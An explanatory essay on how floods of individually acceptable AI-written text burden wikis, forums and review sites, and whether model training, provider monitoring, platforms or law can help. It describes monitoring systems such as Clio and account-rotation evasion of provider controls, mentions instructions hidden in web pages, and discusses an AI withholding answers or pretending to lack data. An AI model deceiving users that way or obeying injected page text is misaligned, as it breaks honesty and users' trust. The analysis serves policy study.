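# Floods of acceptable AI-written text: can model training protect forums, review sites and wikis, or only platforms and policy?

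## How acceptable texts add up to a damaged forum, review site or wiki

An information commons is a shared store of knowledge, such as a wiki, a forum, a review site or an open-source software project, that many people use and few maintain. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Others include Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and the review pages that people read before choosing a restaurant. Hess and Ostrom (2007) use the term interchangeably with "knowledge commons". They describe a commons as any shared resource that is vulnerable to social dilemmas, in which what suits each person works against the group.

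Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a passable contribution to any of these sites in seconds. Most such contributions do little damage individually, and some are useful. Together, they can cause aggregate harm, which is damage that comes from the number or sameness of many outputs that are each acceptable alone. One AI-written answer on a tax forum takes a moderator a few minutes to deal with, but several thousand can use up all the moderators' time and bury carefully written answers, until the regular contributors leave.

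Forty people who have never met, all meaning to help, can cause aggregate harm without any scheme. The harm of a single bad output, such as a libellous review or a recipe for a poison, is different because one can point at the text and name what is wrong with it. Coordinated deception can also involve many texts, but there is a scheme behind them that an investigator could uncover. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, cites a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to post automatically and to coordinate waves of follows and retweets.

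In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Smuha describes a related category, societal harm, which does not reduce to harm to individuals or harm to groups. In a passage quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Smuha attributes this harm to the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character of the practice". Smuha adds that it tends to appear late, which makes it hard to trace to a cause. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a category for harm from technology with so many scattered creators that no one is uniquely accountable, and likens it to a "tragedy of the commons".

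### Hardin's pasture and the volunteers' time

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, because everyone's cattle share the thinner grass. Each herder therefore gains by adding another animal, and they all keep doing so until the pasture fails. None of them is malicious, and each has correctly calculated the effect on their own herd.

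Text seems to fit this story poorly, because reading a wiki article does not use it up. Economists use the term subtractability for how much one person's use of a resource reduces what is left for others. Hess and Ostrom point out that most knowledge has very little subtractability, and that the more people share useful knowledge, the better off everyone is. If text were the only resource involved, a flood of decent articles would be beneficial.

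The scarce resource is the time of the people who check submissions. If an editor spends twelve minutes on one draft, those minutes can't go to another. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, sort goods by subtractability (how much one person's use leaves less for others) and by how hard it is to keep people out. Goods that rank high on both are common-pool resources, which suffer from congestion, overuse and pollution unless somebody sets limits. Checking time on a site with an open submission form ranks high on both. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, apply the same reasoning to software projects, where a contributor who submits unchecked AI-written code gets the credit and a reviewer does the checking. Economists call this burden an externality because it falls on someone other than the person who caused it. Readers' attention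 is limited in much the same way. A person who reads ten reviews before choosing a café learns less if six of them could describe any café.

Hardin also described a reverse form of the tragedy, pollution, in which people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. His examples range from sewage to distracting advertising. Bulk text resembles pollution more closely than overgrazing by cattle.

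Hess and Ostrom's critique is a serious objection to using Hardin at all. They list four mistakes in his argument: he described a resource with no rules of access, unlike most commons; assumed that users hardly talk to each other; assumed that they follow only their immediate self-interest; and saw no remedies besides private ownership and government control. Wikis have rules, discussion pages, bans and editors who care about the result. So Hardin describes what happens if nobody intervenes, without showing that nobody will. However, Ostrom's principles for durable commons come from small, homogeneous groups, and she and Hess left open whether those principles apply to something as large as a knowledge commons.

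### Overloaded checkers

Checking capacity is the amount of submitted material that a site's moderators, editors or maintainers can examine in a given time. On a hypothetical wiki, volunteers have a combined 720 minutes a day and each draft takes 12 minutes to check, so they can check at most 60 drafts a day. If people submit 40, checking them takes 480 minutes and leaves four hours for repairing old articles and helping newcomers.

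Then some users begin to send drafts written by a chatbot, 35 a day in all, each of which took about a minute to make. The wiki now receives 75 drafts a day and checks 60, so the backlog grows by 15 a day. After 30 days it reaches 450 drafts, which would take the whole team seven and a half days to clear even if nothing new came in. Somebody who sends a hand-written draft the next morning waits that long too, because all drafts share one queue. Together, the chatbot users spend 35 minutes a day making drafts that take 420 minutes to check.

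This arithmetic doesn't depend on the drafts' quality. All 35 may be accurate and well sourced, but an editor has to check them to find out. The first 20 AI-written drafts each day only use up editors' spare capacity, and the backlog starts with the twenty-first. That draft is no worse than the 20 before it, so nobody can point to the one that did the damage.

The wiki now reviews 60 drafts a day instead of 40, and if all of them are sound, its readers have more to read. For a wiki that is short of articles, this may well be worth the trouble. But the volunteers no longer do the four hours of other upkeep, everyone's drafts are delayed, and the queue is still growing. Eventually the volunteers must either turn drafts away unread or check faster, and to clear 75 a day they would have 9.6 minutes for each.

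Faster checking is risky with this kind of material. Baltes and colleagues expect reviewers under time pressure to miss defects in generated code because it looks correct on the surface. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites research showing that fluent prose encourages readers to rely on it and to do less of the analytic work that catches errors.

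Similar texts can also overload the people who check them. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating-system kernel, complained that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Baltes and colleagues recount that different people had run the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Even when a report is accurate, someone has to read it to find out that it is a duplicate.

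### Diluted signals

Review sites can be damaged even without a queue, because readers use them to tell good from less good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two cafés deserve average ratings of 4.6 and 3.6 stars. Then 30% of each café's reviews become generic, friendly paragraphs that would fit any café, with an average of 4.5 stars. These need not be fakes, since a customer who had a decent coffee and asked a chatbot for "a nice review" would produce one.

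The better café now shows 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 4.57 stars. The weaker one shows 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 3.87. The visible gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.7. The 4.5 makes no difference to this result, since it enters both averages equally and cancels. Whatever rating the generic reviews carry, if they make up a share *s* of the reviews at both places, then

visible gap = (1 − *s*) × true gap.

The two cafés still rank in the same order, so a patient reader with plenty of reviews still picks the right one. Other readers do worse. A site that rounds to half stars now shows 4.5 against 4.0 instead of 4.5 against 3.5. With few reviews, the smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of reviews needed to separate two averages is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.7 takes about twice as many reviews as a gap of 1.0, if individual ratings vary as much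 as before.

*AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026), a philosophical paper on hollow AI-written work in offices, observes that people also usually judge whether a text is adequate by its fluency, structure, terminology and familiar format. These were useful clues while they took effort to produce. Generative models let people produce them with almost no effort, so a forum reader can no longer take a well-organised answer as evidence that the writer knew the subject. De Fine Licht cautions that the same hollow text may come from a free rider or from an earnest person who lacked time or expertise, and that readers can't tell which from the text alone. The same caution applies to volunteers who lose patience with a sender.

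### Contributors who leave

Both effects give people reasons to stop contributing. A newcomer whose first draft sits unread for a week may not write another. Volunteers who feel used can also quit. In one of the online discussions that Baltes and colleagues analysed, a reviewer of AI-assisted code said of the senders, "They're literally just using you to do their job".

Each departure then makes the backlog grow faster, so a moderate overload may get worse. Suppose the wiki's 720 minutes come from six volunteers with two hours each. If one leaves, capacity drops from 60 drafts a day to 50, and the backlog grows by 25 a day instead of 15. If a second leaves, capacity drops to 40, the number people were sending before any chatbot drafts arrived, and the backlog grows by 35 a day. This example is also invented, and real communities can recruit volunteers as well as lose them.

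Sites can also lose contributors because people ask a chatbot instead. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* summarises quasi-experimental studies (comparisons that use an outside event in place of a controlled trial) which found that the release of ChatGPT sharply reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow. The most likely explanation is that programmers began asking the chatbot instead. The evidence for Wikipedia is more mixed, with effects on readership varying by topic and muted effects on editing. A site can lose contributors this way without receiving a single AI-written post, and stricter rules on submissions would not bring them back, so it would be a mistake to count a forum's whole decline as damage from AI-written text.

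### The falling cost of generation

In each of these examples the texts take less work to make than to check, and making them keeps getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

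How fast the price falls is uncertain. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they find that the decline for any given level of performance slows with time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The exact figure hardly matters for forums and wikis. If a draft cost as much to generate as one of those exam questions, a thousand drafts would have cost $300 at the earlier price and 40 cents at the later one. Checking them at 12 minutes each would take 200 hours in either case. The minute spent prompting and posting still limits the sender, but software can do that too.

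### What counts as slop

People often call such material slop, but the definition is disputed. *Why Slop Matters*, a paper by Kommers and colleagues, is a common academic starting point. It lists three typical properties of AI-generated slop rather than defining it strictly: slop looks competent, takes little effort to make and is easy to produce in bulk.

*AI Slop*, a literature review, describes other views of what makes text slop. The programmer Simon Willison compared slop to spam in 2024, objecting to mindlessly generated text being thrust on someone who did not ask for it. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster stresses that slop is low in quality and usually produced in quantity. An accurate article that nobody requested or reviewed could therefore be slop by Willison's definition but not by the dictionary's. The novelist and critic Cory Doctorow objects that people who send unreviewed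 output to strangers leave them the work of evaluating it. The writer Francesco D'Isa thinks the word expresses cultural anxiety, because most cultural production was always mediocre. The review responds that the hack writers of the eighteenth century were still constrained by the cost of paper and typesetting.

Kommers and colleagues see slop as more than pollution. Their example is a child who enjoys an AI-made video of their father dancing, which no human industry would supply. In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that a video for one child's private amusement lacks the mass production the definition requires. In their view, quantity turns a difference of degree into a difference in kind. That seems right for shared sites, since the private video would never enter anybody's queue there.

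The disagreement has practical consequences. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reported in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared, while accurate AI-assisted ones kept arriving in volume, often hundreds of lines long. Stenberg does not call these slop, because the problems they describe are real, but Baltes and colleagues do, because the padding adds work. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a report on an expert meeting at Columbia University, warns that using one pejorative label for spam, bad taste and experimental art could lead to rules that target the wrong content. Participants placed slop between benign AI content and clearly harmful content, where moderation rules are least effective. The label settles little about aggregate harm. The 35 sound drafts in the wiki example would not be slop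 by Merriam-Webster's definition, but they would still add to the backlog.

### Four places to act

People could intervene at several stages before a text reaches a wiki, and the earliest is the model. Model-level training shapes what a model writes, questions or declines wherever people use it. For instance, a model might ask a user whether anyone has checked the sources before it formats a draft for submission. But within one conversation it sees only one draft, so it cannot tell whether that draft is the only one that day or the thirty-fifth.

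The provider, the company that runs the model, can see requests across its accounts, so it could notice dozens of drafts meant for the same small wiki, at least when the senders all use its service. The platform is the site or community where the text ends up, including its owners, moderators and rules. It sees the queue of submissions directly and knows what its readers need, but it also bears the burden of handling them, and it acts only after the text has arrived.

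Lawmakers are the furthest from any particular draft, but they can impose duties on providers, platforms or senders who would not accept them voluntarily, and can make those who produce the text pay for some of the checking. According to *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the European Union's rules for safe AI currently concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

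## The case for training the model to weigh the total effect

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants its models to consider everyone who might send a given request. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. They reason that many people with different needs send Claude the same message, so its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". A developer who trains a model to answer a question in a certain way therefore decides the response for everyone who asks it, unlike a forum volunteer replying to one stranger.

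A model that weighs the total effect uses policy-level reasoning, which means choosing a response as a rule for everyone who might plausibly send the same request. Training a model to do this can help even a small forum with no staff or filter, because the habit applies wherever people use the model. It also takes effect before a text reaches a moderation queue and requires no work from volunteers.

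### Imagining a thousand senders

Askell and colleagues recommend imagining that 1,000 different users ask which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt somebody, but most are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. It should hesitate more over a request for step-by-step instructions for making the gas, because that wording points more clearly to harm. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result. Others are fine even if most senders intend harm, because those senders could do little damage or because everyone else benefits so much.

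The exercise also works for wiki drafts. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for an encyclopedia article based on a few notes, and that 100 of them would submit it without reading the sources. If the model writes every draft without comment, the wiki's editors must spend 20 hours checking those 100 drafts, at 12 minutes each. If it refuses everyone, it fails the other 900 people. It could instead ask each person whether they have read the sources, which would take the senders 8 hours and 20 minutes in all, at half a minute each. If a minute of a sender's time counts the same as a minute of an editor's, the question saves more time than it takes once it stops 42 of the 100 drafts. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why thinking about all the senders often favours a small hurdle over a refusal. Askell and colleagues warn against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

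With the chemicals, the danger comes from a few ill-meaning senders, so the main task is to estimate how many there are and what they could do. But a flood of wiki drafts can do damage even if nobody means harm. The damage from each draft depends on how many others arrive that day, so a model would have to guess the state of a queue it can't see.

The constitution by Askell and colleagues gives the model factors for weighing a possible harm, including how likely and severe it is and how many people it affects, and generally rates wide-scale societal harms as worse than contained ones. Another factor, how much difference Claude's help makes, weakens the case for holding back, because anyone can get a passable draft from another chatbot.

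Askell and colleagues come closest to addressing aggregate harm when they discuss opinions. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The risk is to what they call "group epistemics", meaning how well a society forms its beliefs together. They want Claude to help people weigh evidence and to avoid encouraging "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". Homogenization is the loss of variety when many people's texts come from the same or similar models. Their reasoning about opinions also applies to a model that gives thousands of customers the same friendly paragraph about a café.

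Anthropic does not expect training alone to prevent misuse. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude will make mistakes in grey areas, and they write that it "is not the only safeguard against misuse". Claude can rely on Anthropic and on operators, the businesses that build products with the model, to have their own safeguards. That arrangement does not include volunteer moderators, who have to deal with whatever gets through.

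### OpenAI's narrower role for the model

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives its models less responsibility for the total effect. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, notes that the company's usage policies prohibit spamming. OpenAI considers such violations hard to address through model behaviour because they depend on what people do with a text after the model has written it. It therefore deals with them mainly at the system level, where it can monitor for unusual activity and act against accounts.

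When OpenAI does appeal to scale, it is sometimes to argue for answering more. It says its models should not avoid a subject if many such refusals together could keep some opinions out of public debate. But in at least one example, the company also considers everyone who might send such a request. A 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. Although he is probably sincere, the recommended response offers general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by posing as the target.

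OpenAI defends the narrower role in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on behalf of a very broad public. It adds that a model rarely knows how someone will use a text or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

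This is a serious objection to any model that refuses to write wiki drafts, because such a model would be enforcing one company's idea of what wikis need. The objection is much weaker against a model that asks the sender a question or looks up the wiki's own rules, because the sender or the wiki then makes the decision.

### Whether a harmless act can be wrong

Someone who posts one AI-written draft can fairly claim that it made no noticeable difference. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is a good excuse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The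 victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He concluded that we should ask whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. Generic reviews fit this pattern. Suppose two rival cafés have 200 reviews each and truly differ by one star. If a generic review takes the place of one genuine review at each café, the visible gap between them shrinks by 0.005 stars, which no reader would notice.

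Shelly Kagan defended ordinary counting of consequences in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). His example is a shop that orders chickens in batches, say of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will do so should expect to cause 1/25 × 25 = 1 extra chicken. The same calculation works for a wiki. Suppose one volunteer quits for every 500 unchecked drafts, and the wiki loses two hours of work a day for a year, or 730 hours, with each departure. The expected loss per draft is then 730/500 = 1.46 hours, or about 88 minutes, on top of the 12 minutes it takes to check.

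Such averages can mislead. Mark Budolfson argued in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that real supply chains contain slack, so one purchase may be far less likely to change anything than the average suggests. A wiki whose reviewers have time for 20 more drafts a day has similar slack, and a sender who knows this has little reason to fear that one more draft will overload them. But a model usually knows nothing about the queue, so the average is a more reasonable guide for it.

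Kagan also argued that Parfit's torture case must contain a threshold. If a victim goes from mild discomfort to agony, some turn of the switch must change how the victim would describe the pain, and each torturer risks making that turn. Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that this doesn't follow, because pain may be vague in the way that baldness is. Someone watching a man lose his hair will at some point start calling him bald, but this doesn't prove that losing one particular hair made him bald. Similarly, a victim may describe the pain differently after a certain turn even though that turn didn't make it feel any worse. If Nefsky is right, in some cases no single act has any expected harm, and counting consequences act by act cannot explain what is wrong in those cases.

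This dispute matters less for a model's developer than for an individual sender. The developer decides how the model will respond to all thousand requests, and so resembles the torturer who turned one victim's switch a thousand times. That decision has a perceptible effect whether or not there is a threshold. This argument removes the excuse that each text is harmless, even if it seems merely to restate the idea of a policy.

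The case for this training is limited by the model's share of the texts. Suppose 30% of the cafés' reviews are generic and five companies' models each write a fifth of the generic ones. If one company's users all posted specific, first-hand reviews instead, the generic share would fall to 24% and the visible gap would grow from 0.70 to 0.76 stars, which is a real but small improvement.

Ordinary people also judge acts by their total effect. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues tested whether people judge an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Participants read about a fishing community in which somebody wants to use a powerful new hook. A few such hooks do no harm, but the fish would disappear if many people used them. Participants found it less acceptable for one person to use the hook when many others wanted to than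 when few did, even though that person's fishing did the same negligible damage in both cases. Children showed a similar pattern.

The participants' judgments depended on how many people would want to do the same, which is close to the constitution's question about everyone who might plausibly send a message. The study is evidence that people find this reasoning natural, not that it is correct. The answer also depends on how the act is described. Far more people are at fault if the question is "What if everyone wrote with a chatbot?" than if it is "What if everyone submitted drafts they had not read?", which does not apply to a careful user who has checked each sentence. A developer who wants a model to universalize, which researchers have begun to test, must also teach it to choose a fair description.

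### Habits that developers could train

Developers can teach a model a habit by training it on sample conversations that demonstrate the habit, by reinforcing the responses that a grader scores highly, or by training it on texts that explain the reasons for the habit. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment and explained reasons to bare rules, because they think a narrow rule can teach a model a broader and worse lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help may learn to protect itself instead of helping people. How well such training carries over to new situations is a separate question.

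Before writing a restaurant review, a model could ask what the customer ate and what was good or bad about it. OpenAI already recommends something similar for a Valentine's Day card, where the model should ask about shared memories because a generic card would be of little use. To train this habit, a developer could reward reviews built from the customer's answers and deduct points for any detail the customer did not supply. If this cut the generic share of the cafés' reviews from 30% to 10%, the visible gap would recover from 0.7 to 0.9 stars. Customers could still invent a meal, and the model could not check. OpenAI also tells its models never to question users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse, so under its rules the purpose of asking must be to improve the review.

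A single conversation is enough to expose a person who wants forty reviews of one café in forty different voices, but somebody else might want the same reviews to test a spam filter. A developer could train on matched pairs of such requests, rewarding the model for declining to write reviews meant for posting and for helping with the test. Without these pairs, the model might learn to refuse anything that involves a large number. Askell and colleagues suggest that policy-level thinking also helps when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But if the pieces are spread over forty accounts, only the provider can connect them, with a tool such as Anthropic's Clio, which finds patterns across conversations.

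**Verifying citations.** A model with web access could open every source and compare it with the sentence it is meant to support before handing over a draft. This is relatively easy to reward, because a grader can check whether the page exists and supports the claim. The benefit to editors depends on how much time it saves them. The hypothetical wiki from earlier has 240 minutes a day for its 35 chatbot drafts, or just under 7 minutes each. To stop the backlog growing, verified citations would have to cut the checking time from 12 minutes per draft to below 7, and editors are unlikely to skip their own checks until they have reason to trust the model's.

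If a developer rewards each response separately, the model can learn to give everyone the same style that graders like. The developer could instead generate a batch of responses to the same request, score each one for quality, and also reward the batch for variety. The risk is getting forty reviews that differ only in their adjectives, which give readers no new information and are harder for moderators to spot as near-copies. Variety helps readers when it comes from different facts and experiences, so the grader would have to look for those.

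An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by opening web pages and submitting forms. It could look up a wiki's policy on AI-written text before posting there, then label the draft, ask its user what to do or hold the draft back. A developer could train this behavior on simulated sites, some of which ban AI text while others require a label or allow one submission a day. Any post that broke the rules would receive no reward, however well written.

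Attackers hide instructions in web pages, so OpenAI has its models treat the text of a page as information and not as commands. This complicates training an agent to obey site rules, because it would need to learn that a posting policy limits what it may do on that site but that the page still can't give it new tasks. OpenAI also wants agents to favour approaches that cause the least disruption to both users and non-users, which would help here because volunteer moderators are non-users. Obeying site rules looks like the most promising of these habits, because the rules contain information about the site's needs that the model lacks.

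### Leaving questions for public forums

A model might also protect forums by leaving some questions to them. When programmers ask a chatbot instead of a forum, the forum collects fewer public answers, and later models have less to learn from. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, suggest that an AI company could gain by holding back on new topics so that people take their questions to a forum. What they call selective response includes staying silent, giving a worse answer than the model could, and claiming to have too little data.

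Their mathematical model starts with a new topic on which the AI has no data. In each round, users choose between the AI and the forum according to how useful they expect each to be. The forum's usefulness never changes. The AI's accuracy rises with the amount of data, *D*, that people have created by posting on the forum. If a share *p* of users get their answer from the AI in a given round, then

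data next round = *D* + (1 − *p*).

The company decides what fraction of its users to answer in each round. Answering more of them brings in revenue now but leaves less data for later.

In a ten-round example, Taitler and Ben-Porat compare a company whose AI always answers with one whose AI stays silent for four rounds and then answers everything. The second company earns about 5% more revenue, and its users are about 8% better off in total. By the fifth round, it has 4 units of data to learn from, while the first has about 3. As a result, 88% of users get their answers from the second company's AI in that round, compared with 71% for the first.

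Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that withholding answers can nearly double users' total benefit in some cases, but in others it raises revenue and leaves users worse off. Not answering benefits users immediately if the AI's answers are clearly worse than the forum's, which in the ten-round example means a usefulness below about 0.37, compared with the forum's 0.5.

The result gives only limited support for keeping forums alive. The forum gets more questions during the rounds when the AI stays silent, but the AI then improves faster and takes more users in every later round. In the example, the forum receives about half as many questions in rounds five to ten as it would if the AI had always answered. The calculation also holds the forum's usefulness constant, so a forum with hardly any visitors remains as good as a busy one. We therefore cannot use it to predict whether the volunteers would stay.

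The example also has only one AI company. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that if there were several, users might go to a competitor instead of a forum. They compare this to Hardin's tragedy of the commons, because every company would benefit from the fresh data but perhaps none would be willing to lose users to get it.

Some versions of the strategy would also be dishonest. Askell and colleagues want Claude never to create false impressions of itself, which rules out pretending not to know. OpenAI also counts deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying, unless someone with authority over the model has explicitly allowed it. An honest model could give its best answer, mention that the topic is new and suggest a forum where people may know more, but this would probably send fewer people to the forum than silence would.

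Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose an exchange instead. The AI company sends a forum some of the questions its model could not resolve, and the forum publishes those it wants. The forum gets interesting questions in return for expert answers the company can learn from. The company does not pay the forum, because volunteers might resent seeing their unpaid work sold, and a forum that depended on the payments could lose its independence.

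Fono and colleagues simulated this using three fairly small language models and real questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They measured a question's value to the AI company by how poorly the model predicted its wording, and its value to the forum by its view count. The two measures often favoured different questions. Even so, the company obtained 51–63%, and the forum 58–70%, of the benefit estimated for an ideal arrangement in which both sides shared everything they knew.

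Views are a rough measure of what a forum needs, since there may be nobody willing to answer a popular question. The forum's score also leaves out the work of sorting through the company's proposals. The company can send only a limited number each round, but if volunteers sort them, that still takes some of the checking time that forums are already short of.

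## The case for AI companies watching patterns across accounts

When someone asks a chatbot for a list of search keywords, nothing in the conversation shows whether two hundred other accounts want the same list. A forum moderator sees only what people post, often under names that reveal little about who wrote it. The provider can check whether other accounts are making the same request before most of the text reaches any site. OpenAI relies on this advantage when it leaves spam mainly to account monitoring.

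A provider can also act against the sender. A model can decline a request, but the same person can reword it a minute later. Closing the account stops it from producing text for any site, including forums that have no moderators.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in how people use Claude without staff having to read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A Claude model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then uses the embeddings to group the descriptions. A model reads a sample from each group, writes a title and summary for the group, and arranges thousands of groups under broader headings.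 An analyst then browses the groups on a map and picks out any that look suspicious.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

In one case, Clio turned up a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners use such keywords to make their pages rank higher in search results. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Because Clio compares meanings, it can group requests even when varied wording would defeat a simple search for repeated phrases.

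Anthropic does not ban anyone just because Clio has put their conversations in a suspicious group. A few authorised employees first review the conversations.

### Summarising one account's activity

One busy account can also do harm that isn't visible in any single request. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A user who tells it to click a button on a website may be testing the page or running a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. Software that scores each interaction separately can't distinguish between these two uses.

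*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes Anthropic's solution. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of pages, into a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then summarise them together, usually those from a single user's interactions. Its report describes the overall pattern, rates how harmful it looks and cites typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the pattern looks suspicious, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

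Anthropic employees compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. At 96% accuracy, a report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 inaccurate ones. That hardly matters for a click farm, which does the same thing in all 300 interactions, but it could matter if a ban depended on two or three incidents. Sumers and colleagues found the overall reports highly reliable in practice, though they say the quality of the reports is harder to measure.

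Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they had seen was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They call their method early research. Clio is also an early system, and its published tests used models that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic still uses it, under the name Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

### Networks that companies have caught

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Many of their requests fell into what the company calls a "gray zone", where someone who wants a text translated or a website built may be a scammer or an ordinary customer. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in what an actor does over time.

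OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest example for shared sites. A user linked to a Russian network asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators later found six of them on six different X accounts. To a moderator, any one of these would have looked like an ordinary comment from an ordinary-looking account, but OpenAI could see that they all came from the same prompt. One tweet got more than 150,000 views and another only 57, a difference that OpenAI attributes mainly to the accounts' follower counts.

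Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One account, which investigators traced to a French advertising agency, supplied about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. In Kenya, somebody used Claude to produce political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. That person also used the template to promote retail brands, which is close to writing fake reviews.

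Few real readers responded to the 8,913 articles, and Anthropic rates the operation's impact as low. But readership is a poor measure of the burden on a site that checks what it publishes. If the agency had sent those articles to the hypothetical wiki from earlier, whose editors can check 60 drafts a day, the editors would have needed about five months to check them all, even if they had rejected every one.

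These cases show that providers can catch bulk operations, but not what share they catch. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Most involve politics, fraud or hacking, and none involves a flood of forum answers or wiki drafts. Google also publishes threat reports. Anthropic mentions one from 2026 on adversarial distillation, in which a company queries a rival's model in bulk to train its own, but that is a different problem from spam.

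### Rate limits, prices and identity checks

Providers can also make bulk use harder without investigating anyone. A rate limit caps how much one account can request in a given period. Suppose the cap is 20 drafts a day. It wouldn't affect 35 people who each want one wiki draft, but someone who wants 600 a day would need 30 accounts. That is inconvenient but possible. According to Anthropic, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three stories.

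Prices would have to rise a great deal to matter. If the later price in the earlier example rose a hundredfold, a draft would still cost only four cents, far less than the editor's time. The provider would also have to charge students and office workers the higher price, because it doesn't know which drafts will end up on a wiki.

Identity checks could stop one person from opening 30 accounts. In 2026 Anthropic was introducing them for "a few use cases", according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). But determined users have found ways around other account controls. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a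 second pool.

Even imperfect identity checks may deter casual spammers, such as a café owner who wants forty flattering reviews, because they are unlikely to put much effort into evading the checks. But checks strict enough to stop professionals would also shut out honest people who lack suitable documents or need to remain anonymous.

### Privacy and mistaken bans

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, and many would object to a company searching those conversations for patterns. For research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic drops both protections for safety work, because investigators need to know whose account to ban, and lets a small number of staff trace results to individual accounts. The main safeguard in safety work is then the restriction on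 who can see the results.

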